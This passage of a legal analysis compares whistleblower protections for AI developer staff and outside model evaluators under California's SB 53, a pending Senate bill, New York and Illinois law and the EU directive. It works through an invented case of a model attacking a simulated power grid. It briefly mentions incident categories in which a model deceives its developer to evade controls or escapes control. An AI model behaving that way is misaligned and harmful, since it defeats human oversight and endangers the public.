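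The law also excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot. The law makes another exclusion for harm caused by the model together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

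SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can still kill people, as the atomic tests in Nevada did. The exclusion could matter a good deal because the Defense Department buys AI from several frontier developers.

The fifth part of the definition could be a problem for A. Somebody presumably told the model to attack the simulated grid, and LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. A could answer that someone who gives one instruction and does nothing more is not providing what the statute calls "oversight, intervention, or supervision". That seems the better reading when the model planned and carried out the attack alone, but the text is ambiguous.

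The definition is broad enough that a frontier developer's safety staff can also report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models. Most of the developer's own duties concern frontier models, those above the 10^26 threshold, but the whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident separately. In the whistleblower chapter, there are four kinds:

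- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

The developer must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition for these reports is slightly narrower, because stolen weights count only if someone dies or is hurt. A's result fits none of the four kinds because nobody was harmed and the model did not deceive its developer.

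A can still report it. For employees, the term matters mainly because it helps determine who is a covered employee, and it does not limit what they can report. The statute protects reports of a danger resulting from a foreseeable risk, so a covered employee can warn of a catastrophe before it happens. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* blurred this point when it said that protection usually begins only after someone has been hurt. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the outlet that employees can report before any harm occurs.

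### How sure the employee has to be

"Reasonable cause to believe" is partly an objective standard. The person reporting must honestly believe that the danger exists, and the facts they know must be enough for a reasonable person to believe it too. They do not have to prove that it exists. If they reasonably estimate that an attack could kill 200 people and a later study finds that it could kill only 20, they are still protected.

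SB 53 uses a looser standard for the anonymous internal reporting channel that large developers must set up. A covered employee can use it if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, so the belief must be honest but doesn't need good grounds. LawAI points out that the two standards are poorly matched. Suppose a junior researcher misreads a test log and honestly reports a danger through the channel, and the company works out who sent the report. The researcher used the channel properly, but they have no retaliation claim under SB 53 if no reasonable person would have read the log that way.

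While the bill was pending, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked legislators in *Some Thoughts on SB 53* to explicitly protect good-faith reports, even if the risk turned out to be below the bill's threshold. The law already protects people who make reasonable mistakes, so the change would mainly have helped those whose mistakes were honest but careless.

The other laws and bills use much the same standard as SB 53's retaliation clause. Under S. 1792 and New York's law, protection depends on what the employee "reasonably believes", and the EU directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of the report. The text of S. 1792 requires more than good faith, although Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes good faith as all the bill requires. The laws and bills differ much more in how serious the danger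 has to be.

### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

Decades ago, Congress put this phrase into the law that protects federal employees, and courts have since interpreted it. The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and the government dismissed her. A federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. In 2010 it held that the law protected her warning about traffic accidents on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four.

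This ruling supports the view of Sayidali and colleagues that courts have not required a catastrophe. However, courts have required more than a possibility of harm. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a prison camp psychologist had complained about the camp's suicide-watch arrangements, and the same court rejected his claim because it found the danger too speculative.

A would have a decent argument under the *Chambers* test. The harm would be serious, and it could come soon because the public already has the model. Likelihood is harder to establish, because a real attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, and a real grid may have defences that the simulation lacked. Before release, the argument would have been weaker on both timing and likelihood, although a warning could have done the most good then.

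Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which covers private employers, uses the same phrase. Before 2022, an employee had to report an actual violation of law that also created such a danger. Since an amendment that year, a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is enough. LawAI says that a danger to one person can qualify. In *Villarin v. Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012), a case about a school nurse who had reported suspected child abuse, a New York appeals court found nothing in the statute that required several victims. Other New York courts had read the law more narrowly in cases about a single patient, so LawAI's reading is plausible but not certain.

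New York wrote no special danger test for AI staff when it passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. They rely on section 740, whose danger test is broader than the one for AI staff in California.

### The two definitions in S. 1792

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 1792, protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, "by theft or other means". The definition requires no deaths, damage or actual theft. A security engineer who found a model's weights on a badly protected server could report it under the bill. In California, the engineer would need to show a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, perhaps because the developer had promised better security in its framework. The fault that A found does not meet the Senate bill's definition of a vulnerability,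 because nobody can steal the model by exploiting it.

An "AI violation" can be either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The first branch leaves out state laws, so it would not cover a report that a developer had broken SB 53. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend adding AI-related state laws because these are multiplying faster than federal ones. Luskin would also add breaches of a company's internal safety protocols, and cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as a case this would have covered. SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

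Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains them, that the bill does not define an appropriate response, and that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. They add that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. That last point overstates the burden somewhat, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a violation occurred, even if they are wrong.

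The timing is a bigger problem. If A had warned a supervisor on the day of the test, the company would not yet have had a chance to respond, so A could not have reported a failure to respond. The bill protects reports to supervisors, but only on the same subjects as reports to regulators. Read literally, it could leave an employee's first warning unprotected and cover only a second one, made after managers had ignored the first. A court might avoid this odd result, but Congress could prevent it by deleting the words about a failure to respond.

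### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU directive covers breaches of EU law and has no separate test for danger. However, it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, and it protects reports based on reasonable suspicion that a breach has happened or is very likely to happen. An employee can therefore report before the company has done anything wrong.

How much this helps depends on the AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, and it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The invented model took more than ten times as many. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or security, and the definition gives no minimum number of deaths. If A worked in the EU, A could argue that the developer had failed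 to mitigate a risk it knew about. A probably could not report a danger that the developer had assessed and mitigated properly, even if it still worried A.

### Three versions of the invented case

Suppose that each law covers someone in A's job, and that A estimates how many people a real attack of this kind would kill. In the first version, the attack would kill 49 people. In the second, it would kill 51 in a single incident. In the third, criminals would use the model against many small utilities, one at a time, and kill hundreds in total.

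| Law or bill | 49 deaths | 51 deaths in one incident | Hundreds of deaths over many incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as a danger | No, unless injuries or damage pass the threshold | Yes, if the model acted without human oversight | Probably not |
| SB 53, as a violation | Probably, if the safety report was misleading | Yes, if the safety report was misleading | Probably, if the safety report was misleading |
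| S. 1792 (pending) | Yes, if the developer failed to respond appropriately | Same | Same |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU directive | Yes, if the developer breached the AI Act or was very likely to | Same | Same |

The table's entries for S. 1792 and section 740 are based on the assumption that A's evidence shows the danger is likely enough to pass a test like the one in *Chambers*.

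LawAI's 49-death example, which is meant to show how arbitrary California's threshold is, depends on what A is estimating. If A is confident that an attack would kill about 49 people and do little other harm, SB 53 does not cover the danger. A one-in-ten chance of 490 deaths has the same expected toll, but it is a risk of more than 50 deaths, so A could report it if a one-in-ten chance is "material", which the statute does not define. Serious injuries also count, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would probably be enough. An attack on a power grid might also pass the $1 billion test without killing anyone, though it is unclear how much of the cost of a blackout counts as property damage.

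The single-incident rule leaves a larger gap. SB 53 covers one attack that kills 51 people, but not a series of smaller attacks that kills hundreds, unless a court treats the series as one incident. The federal test has no such rule. In *Chambers*, the court protected a warning about traffic accidents, which also kill a few people at a time.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly fills the gap, because it depends on what the developer said rather than on how many people would die. The threshold still matters somewhat, because the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and a developer could argue that a statement about an attack with 49 victims falls outside the ban. That argument seems weak in the invented case, where the developer claimed generally that its safeguards worked.

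### The dispute over breadth

Critics of SB 53 say its threshold will silence people whose concerns are serious but uncertain. LawAI says the threshold is high and difficult to calculate, particularly for new risks whose effects nobody has measured. Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, protects whistleblowers without setting a minimum sum. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law does not require such proof, but an employee who reads the definition without a lawyer could easily think it does and stay silent.

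In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that SB 53 was too vague, calling the terms of its danger test "inherently subjective". They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that existing law draws a clearer line because it protects reports of illegal acts. They also said, wrongly, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects reports of substantial dangers to public health. Its whistleblower section covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended limits on the protections. He told the Public Press that if they went too far, more people would use them unfairly against companies and trade secrets could get out.

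Courts already reject speculative dangers under the federal test, and every law here requires the employee to have reasonable grounds. These limits help address the reasonable concern that an agency with few AI experts could waste its time on speculative reports. Specifying a death toll doesn't make SB 53 much clearer. Two competent researchers could agree on every detail of A's test and still disagree about whether a real attack would kill 30 people or 300, since that depends on the attacker, the target and how quickly engineers restored power.

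The number also seems to have come more from bargaining than from science. In July 2025 an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and by September it was 50. The lower threshold covers more dangers, but an employee still has to estimate a death toll before knowing whether a report is protected. If the developer retaliates and A sues, the developer's lawyers can dispute both the danger and the estimate.

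## Which people are protected: employees, contractors and outside evaluators

Someone who warns of a serious danger can still lose their job if the law does not cover people in their position. Whistleblower laws are mostly part of employment law, so they are built around the relationship between an employee and an employer. An AI company's own employee fits that pattern easily, but many of these laws were not written for an outside evaluator, whose warning is about a client.

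### The two tiers in SB 53

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not "covered employees", so they can report a breach of SB 53 itself (text on FindLaw). Only covered employees, whose jobs include responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Other employees lack only this additional protection, which the San Francisco Public Press did not make clear when it wrote that the law excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff.

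A is a covered employee on any reading, but it is less clear who else is. LawAI expects the term to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it also describes a broader and a narrower reading. On the broader one, everyone who works on information security could be "responsible" for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, because these incidents include theft of a model's weights that causes loss of property. On the narrower one, the term might cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that handles catastrophic risks. The security engineer who notices odd network traffic would be covered on the broader reading but might not be on the narrower one.

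A developer's notices may help show which employees it considers covered. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. A developer that sends yearly notices has to decide who receives them, so an employee who has acknowledged one has good evidence that the company regarded them as covered. A displayed notice is much weaker evidence because it isn't addressed to specific employees.

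The first tier, section 1102.5, does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. A developer could use this exception against staff who reveal an unpublished test result. The lawyer who knows which paragraph was cut from the safety report is in a worse position, because that knowledge probably came from privileged work. SB 53's own section has no such exception, so A benefits from being a covered employee even when reporting a plain violation of SB 53.

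The second tier also applies only if the employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. There may well be more, but outsiders cannot easily check how much computing power a company has used.

### How contractors dropped out of SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced that list with "covered employees". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

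It is unclear who asked for the change. Senator Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi defended the limits by citing the companies' fear of leaks. That fear explains why the companies wanted fewer people protected, but it is a weak reason to exclude contractors in particular, since they can see the same secrets as staff. SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to authorities or certain people inside the company, regardless of who makes them.

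The gap affects many people. LawAI says developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. It also compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that the federal laws all protect contractors.

The amendment may have removed less than it appears to. California generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company can show that it does not control how they work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business doing that kind of work. Testing models is arguably part of a model developer's usual business, so a freelance red-teamer could legally be an employee whatever the contract says. The rule does have exceptions for some professionals and for dealings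 between businesses. LawAI makes this argument more cautiously, and only for contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts.

In California, two companies can also be joint employers of the same person, which helps explain Greenberg Traurig's advice about suppliers' contracts. An embedded evaluator who takes daily instructions from the developer's managers might be able to use this rule. B probably could not, because B takes instructions from the testing firm's managers.

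### B's position in California

LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. B's firm is one of these providers, but B has somewhat more protection as its employee, because Section 1102.5 binds the firm like any other employer. The section applies even if someone other than the employer broke the law. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a California appeals court applied it to a worker who had reported suspected fraud by colleagues. If B tells the attorney general that the developer's safety report was misleading, the testing firm may not punish B for it unless the trade-secret exception applies.

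If the developer broke no law, B needs the second tier. The definition on FindLaw covers "an employee responsible for assessing" the risk of critical safety incidents, without specifying the employer, so B could argue that it includes an outside evaluator's staff who assess those risks. The developer would answer that the legislature had just removed contractors and is very unlikely to have meant to keep their staff. It could add that the rules on workplace notices seem to assume that covered employees work for the developer. B's argument is weaker than the developer's, but the US Supreme Court accepted an argument similar to B's about a different law in 2014.

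### *Lawson v. FMR*

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds under contract. The funds counted as public companies but had no employees of their own. Lawson thought the accounting methods overstated the funds' expenses. Zang thought a draft filing for the SEC described some of the funds inaccurately. Carlton Fields notes that both first raised their concerns with Fidelity rather than the SEC. Zang's employer dismissed him, and Lawson resigned after what she described as a series of reprisals.

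Lawson and Zang sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its retaliation section forbids a public company, or any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one, from punishing "an employee" for reporting certain kinds of fraud, but does not specify whose employee. Fidelity argued that the section covered only the public company's own staff, and a federal appeals court agreed. According to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, holding that the section also protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. The Court did not decide whether anyone had retaliated against Lawson or Zang.

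Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion began with the statute's text and concluded that "a contractor may not retaliate against its own employee", as quoted in Hamilton and Waltemath's *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company’s private contractors*. Contractors rarely have power over their clients' staff, so on Fidelity's reading the ban on retaliation by contractors would have done almost nothing. Fidelity suggested that the ban was aimed at consultants whom companies hire to carry out layoffs, but the Court saw no sign that Congress had been worried about them.

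Ginsburg also relied on the law's purpose. Congress passed it after the energy company Enron collapsed, knowing that outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to notice the fraud. Excluding them would have left a "huge hole" in the law, a phrase quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Opens a Pandora’s Box of Whistleblower Litigation*. Littler explains that excluding them would also have exempted almost the whole mutual fund industry, because the funds had no staff to protect.

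Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the ruling had "a stunning reach". In an example quoted by the ABA Journal, a parent who works at Walmart stops employing a babysitter who has said that the parent's teenage son may be involved in an online purchase fraud. The babysitter could bring a federal case because the babysitter's employer works for a public company. Orrick's *Babysitters at the Gate* points out that the law covers reports of mail and wire fraud, which may have nothing to do with shareholders.

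Ginsburg saw little evidence that such cases would follow, and mentioned two possible limits. First, a company might count as a contractor only if its work lasts "a significant period of time", a phrase quoted in Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014). Second, the law might protect only reports about the contractor's work for the public company. The Court did not decide whether either limit applies, because managing a fund's investments would satisfy both.

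### How far *Lawson* would help an AI testing firm's staff

If the developer is a public company, such as Alphabet or Meta, B is in much the same position as Zang. Both work for a contractor and believe the client is giving the public or investors inaccurate information. B's report also concerns the work the client hired the firm to do. A standing agreement to test every new model would probably last long enough to count, but a two-week job before a single release might not.

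However, B would need a reasonable belief that the developer had broken an SEC rule or committed a type of fraud listed in Sarbanes-Oxley. A safety report that hides a failed test might mislead investors. If the developer published the result and released the model anyway, there would be a danger but probably no fraud, and the Act would not help. The Act also does not help B if the developer is privately held and has not registered any securities, however large it is.

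*Lawson* does not help B's argument about SB 53 either. Ginsburg's strongest point was that Congress had banned retaliation by contractors and must have meant to protect somebody from it. SB 53 bans retaliation only by "a frontier developer", and that ban still has a purpose if it protects only the developer's own staff. Legislators who want to protect people like B could copy the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley and also forbid a developer's contractors and subcontractors to retaliate.

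### Wider federal and state laws

S. 1792 would cover more people than SB 53, because its definition of a "covered individual" is not limited to people who work on safety. The bill already included contractors when Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence-bill amendment with adding them. It would also apply to employers other than AI companies, contrary to what Legal 500 implies. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work, so it would cover someone at a bank or hospital who reported a danger from an AI system there.

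The bill treats the testing firm as B's employer, so it would protect B's internal reports only if they went to people at that firm. It would cover B for telling a manager there or a regulator. Evaluators normally tell the developer's safety team first, but the bill would not clearly protect B for doing that.

New York's section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors who have no staff of their own. The Illinois Whistleblower Act, with amendments effective in 2025, covers warnings of substantial and specific dangers and uses a test much like California's to determine who is an employee. AI workers in Illinois can rely on it in addition to any protection under the state's new AI law, SB 315. Both statutes would suit A well, but they protect reports about a practice "of the employer", and B's warning is about a client. B could argue that the testing firm's own silence is a dangerous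 practice, though a court might find that argument strained. California's AB 1405 would partly address this problem by protecting an AI auditor's own staff.

Some private-sector workers may already have federal protection because their employer has federal contracts or grants. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain officials or to Congress. A similar law covers employees of Defense Department contractors. If an AI developer sells its models to the government, its employees may be able to use one of these laws even if nobody broke a rule. It is less clear how closely the danger has to relate to the government contract, and there are exclusions for intelligence work.

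The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects federal employees. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed another route in its draft for the defence bill, a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents that would include provisions for protected disclosures. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes the other details as vague.

### When the testing firm loses the client

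If the testing firm dismissed B for reporting, several of the laws above would let B sue. If the developer instead dropped the firm or cut off its access to new models, American employment law would generally give the firm no claim, because the firm is not an employee.

B can easily lose the job if the firm loses the client. Suppose the developer does not renew its contract and the firm lays off B six months later for lack of work. B would have to show that the firm acted because of the report and not because of the lost revenue, which may be impossible if the firm is telling the truth. If the developer instead demands that B be taken off the project, the firm could be sued for agreeing or lose its largest contract for refusing. A law that binds only B's employer puts all the legal pressure on the firm, which has less power than the developer.

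US law protects contractors from losing a customer in one situation, when the customer is a government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who had often criticised it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from such retaliation. The First Amendment does not bind private developers, so a firm that tests their models would need protection in its contract or in a new statute.

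The EU directive goes much further. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, as well as people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. That last group clearly includes B. The directive also covers former workers and applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and "facilitators", who help someone make a report in confidence. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves out family members, because in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI.

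Most importantly for B, Article 4 also protects companies that the whistleblower owns, works for or is connected with through work. Article 19 lists early termination of a contract for goods or services and industry-wide blacklisting as forms of retaliation. If B reported a breach of the AI Act and the developer cancelled the firm's contract in response, the firm could have a claim of its own. Retaliation would be harder to prove if the developer let the contract run out and chose another tester, since companies change suppliers for many reasons. Protection under the directive also depends on a breach of EU law and on national rules, so a firm in California working for a Californian developer could not count on it.

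### When giving warnings is part of the job

An AI auditor's job is to find and report dangers. Employers have sometimes argued that a warning does not count as whistleblowing when giving it is one of the person's duties, which lawyers call "duty speech".

Excluding reports written as part of the job would remove protection from the people most likely to find a serious fault. The argument for the exclusion has some basis, since a safety researcher may write dozens of critical test reports a year, and if each is a protected disclosure, a company may fear a lawsuit whenever it dismisses a poor researcher. But the company can still dismiss someone who has made a protected report, and the researcher would have to connect the dismissal with the report to win a lawsuit.

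In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a prosecutor said his superiors had punished him for a memo questioning a search warrant. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Whistleblower statutes can protect more speech, but a federal appeals court had already read a similar limit into the Whistleblower Protection Act in *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001). Congress removed most of that limit in 2012 but kept a stricter test of proof for federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, a group that might include some government AI inspectors.

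Decisions in two other regulated industries support protecting employees whose job includes reporting problems. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), a federal appeals court protected a quality inspector at a nuclear plant, reasoning that safety regulation would not work if employers could dismiss inspectors for finding problems. In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), a Labor Department review board held that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections do not exclude reports that an internal auditor makes as part of the job.

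California's Section 1102.5 protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53's whistleblower section omits those words, so a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately left disclosures made as part of the job unprotected. A court would probably reject that reading, because SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for these risks, and the reading would remove protection from nearly everyone the section covers. The legislature could have avoided the dispute by repeating the phrase.

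S. 1792 does not mention job duties either. A court might follow *Robinson*, because the bill and Sarbanes-Oxley both borrow their rules of proof from the same aviation law. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), Connecticut's highest court took a broader approach under a state law that protects free speech at both private and public employers. It held that the law can protect comments made as part of the job if they concern serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety.

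Even where the law protects reports that people make as part of their jobs, a routine test report can get lost among many others, and the developer may say that nobody understood it as a complaint. A tester who believes the published safety report is misleading would be wise to send their employer a separate, dated memo explaining why, whether they work for the developer or an outside testing firm.

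### Which roles each law covers

The table applies only to reports made to a permitted recipient about a subject the law covers. In the table, "freelancer" means an individual the developer hires directly.

| Law or bill | Safety staff (A) | Other staff | Freelancer | Testing firm's employee (B) | Testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, dangers | Yes | Only if responsible for these risks | Only if legally an employee with such responsibility | Probably not | No |
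| California Section 1102.5, violations | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for trade secrets and legal privilege | Only if legally an employee | Yes, against the testing firm, with the same exceptions | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have no staff | Doubtful | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | Only if legally an employee | Doubtful | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, if the developer is a public company | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, against the testing firm | No |
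| Federal contractor laws, if the developer is a contractor | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only if the testing firm is also a federal contractor, subcontractor or grantee | No |
| S. 1792 (pending) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the testing firm | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the testing firm and the developer | Yes, if B reports |

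## Where a report can go: company channels, authorities and the public

SB 53 covers A, and A can reasonably describe the failed test as a danger or a violation. But A loses that protection by reporting to the wrong recipient, such as a journalist or the power companies that the model could attack.

Most people try their employer first. *Call on AI Companies*, a LessWrong appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem at work. Award recipients are a small and unusual group, but A has a good practical reason to report internally first, because the developer can fix its safeguards much faster than any regulator can force it to.

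### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter wanted better company channels but did not want staff to depend on them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
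3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with all of these and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they thought staff should stay free to go to the public.

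### The anonymous channel in SB 53

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing.

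This is less than the letter asked for. The channel ends at the company's board, so it gives A no anonymous route to a regulator or an independent organisation. The law also does not mention former staff or define "reasonable". LawAI points out that a company could put the channel under an executive whom a report might accuse, or under its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company.

Anonymity may not protect A much either. LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many of the people who use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying. Perhaps four people know about the simulated power grid, so describing the test would narrow the suspects to those four. A could leave out the details, but then the company would have little to investigate.

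The timetable is also a problem, because if A reports the failed test a week before release, the directors may not hear of it until the model has been public for two months. Meanwhile, the company can truthfully state in its monthly update that the investigation is continuing. A would do better to report early to a named manager as well, giving up anonymity for speed. A would also do better to name any executive who approved the misleading safety report, because the rule that keeps accused officers from seeing A's report would not otherwise apply.

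### The companies' own policies

SB 53 does not require developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), rates six developers and lists only OpenAI's policy as public. It finds that none of the six publishes outcomes, such as how many reports it received and what it did about them. The Information reports that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign on these policies.

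OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for giving few specific guarantees to staff whom the company could dismiss at will. It also objected that the reporting channels ran through OpenAI's legal team, which would defend the company if a whistleblower later sued. OpenAI may have revised the policy since.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic later published the policy behind the anonymous channel. According to AIWI, staff send anonymous reports through NAVEX, which is third-party software, but the policy covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Other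 misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI also thinks the channel is open to research partners and evaluation organisations. If so, someone in B's position could use it, although SB 53 does not require Anthropic to give them access.

Less is public about the other companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own and relied on Google's general code of conduct. In the institute's survey for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

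The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had earlier scored the policies against ISO 37002, an international guideline on whistleblowing systems. The scores below are from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025).

| Company | Overall | Ease of finding the policy | Range of people protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 8 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 0 | 2 |
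| Meta | 2.44 | 8 | 2 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 0 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ISO 37002 benchmark | 8.35 | 10 | 10 |

These scores partly measure secrecy. Anthropic got nothing for accessibility because outsiders could not read its policy, and it would presumably score higher now. Even an excellent policy would score badly if it were private, though privacy also makes it harder for staff who are thinking of leaving to check the policy with a lawyer. The low scores for the range of people protected are more worrying, because even OpenAI's public policy got only 3. Anthropic came first with a C+ in the institute's newer index, published in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That grade covers a company's safety work as a whole, so it is weak evidence about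 whistleblowing.

OpenAI went a long way towards meeting the letter's first commitment when it dropped its non-disparagement clause. Anonymous channels are now more common, but they lead to the company's own staff and directors, not to an independent organisation. Developers have conceded least on publication. None appears to have promised not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after its internal channels fail. That promise would help A most if the developer ignored the report.

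### California's two offices

If the developer does nothing, A can call the whistleblower hotline run by California's attorney general. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the attorney general must refer calls to the appropriate authority, and both must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. This duty lapses after the review, but because it exists, LawAI overstates the gap when it says that California's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements.

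SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from requests under the state's public records law. The attorney general may still pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the risk of exposing the employee's identity, although SB 53 does protect that identity in the attorney general's yearly summary of reports. An employee may therefore want to ask who else will see the report before giving a name.

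Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it made a misleading statement or ignored its own framework. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers. If nobody broke a law, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. The office could warn other parts of government and question the developer, but the developer might refuse to answer.

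The California Attorney General's office is still acquiring expertise in AI. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is building in-house knowledge through a programme on AI oversight. The harms he discussed were chatbots having sexual conversations with children or explaining how to commit suicide. Investigating these serious harms takes different skills from judging whether a model can attack a power grid. Ganz and Koch say the office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not give the number of respondents, so the result may reflect only a handful of people.

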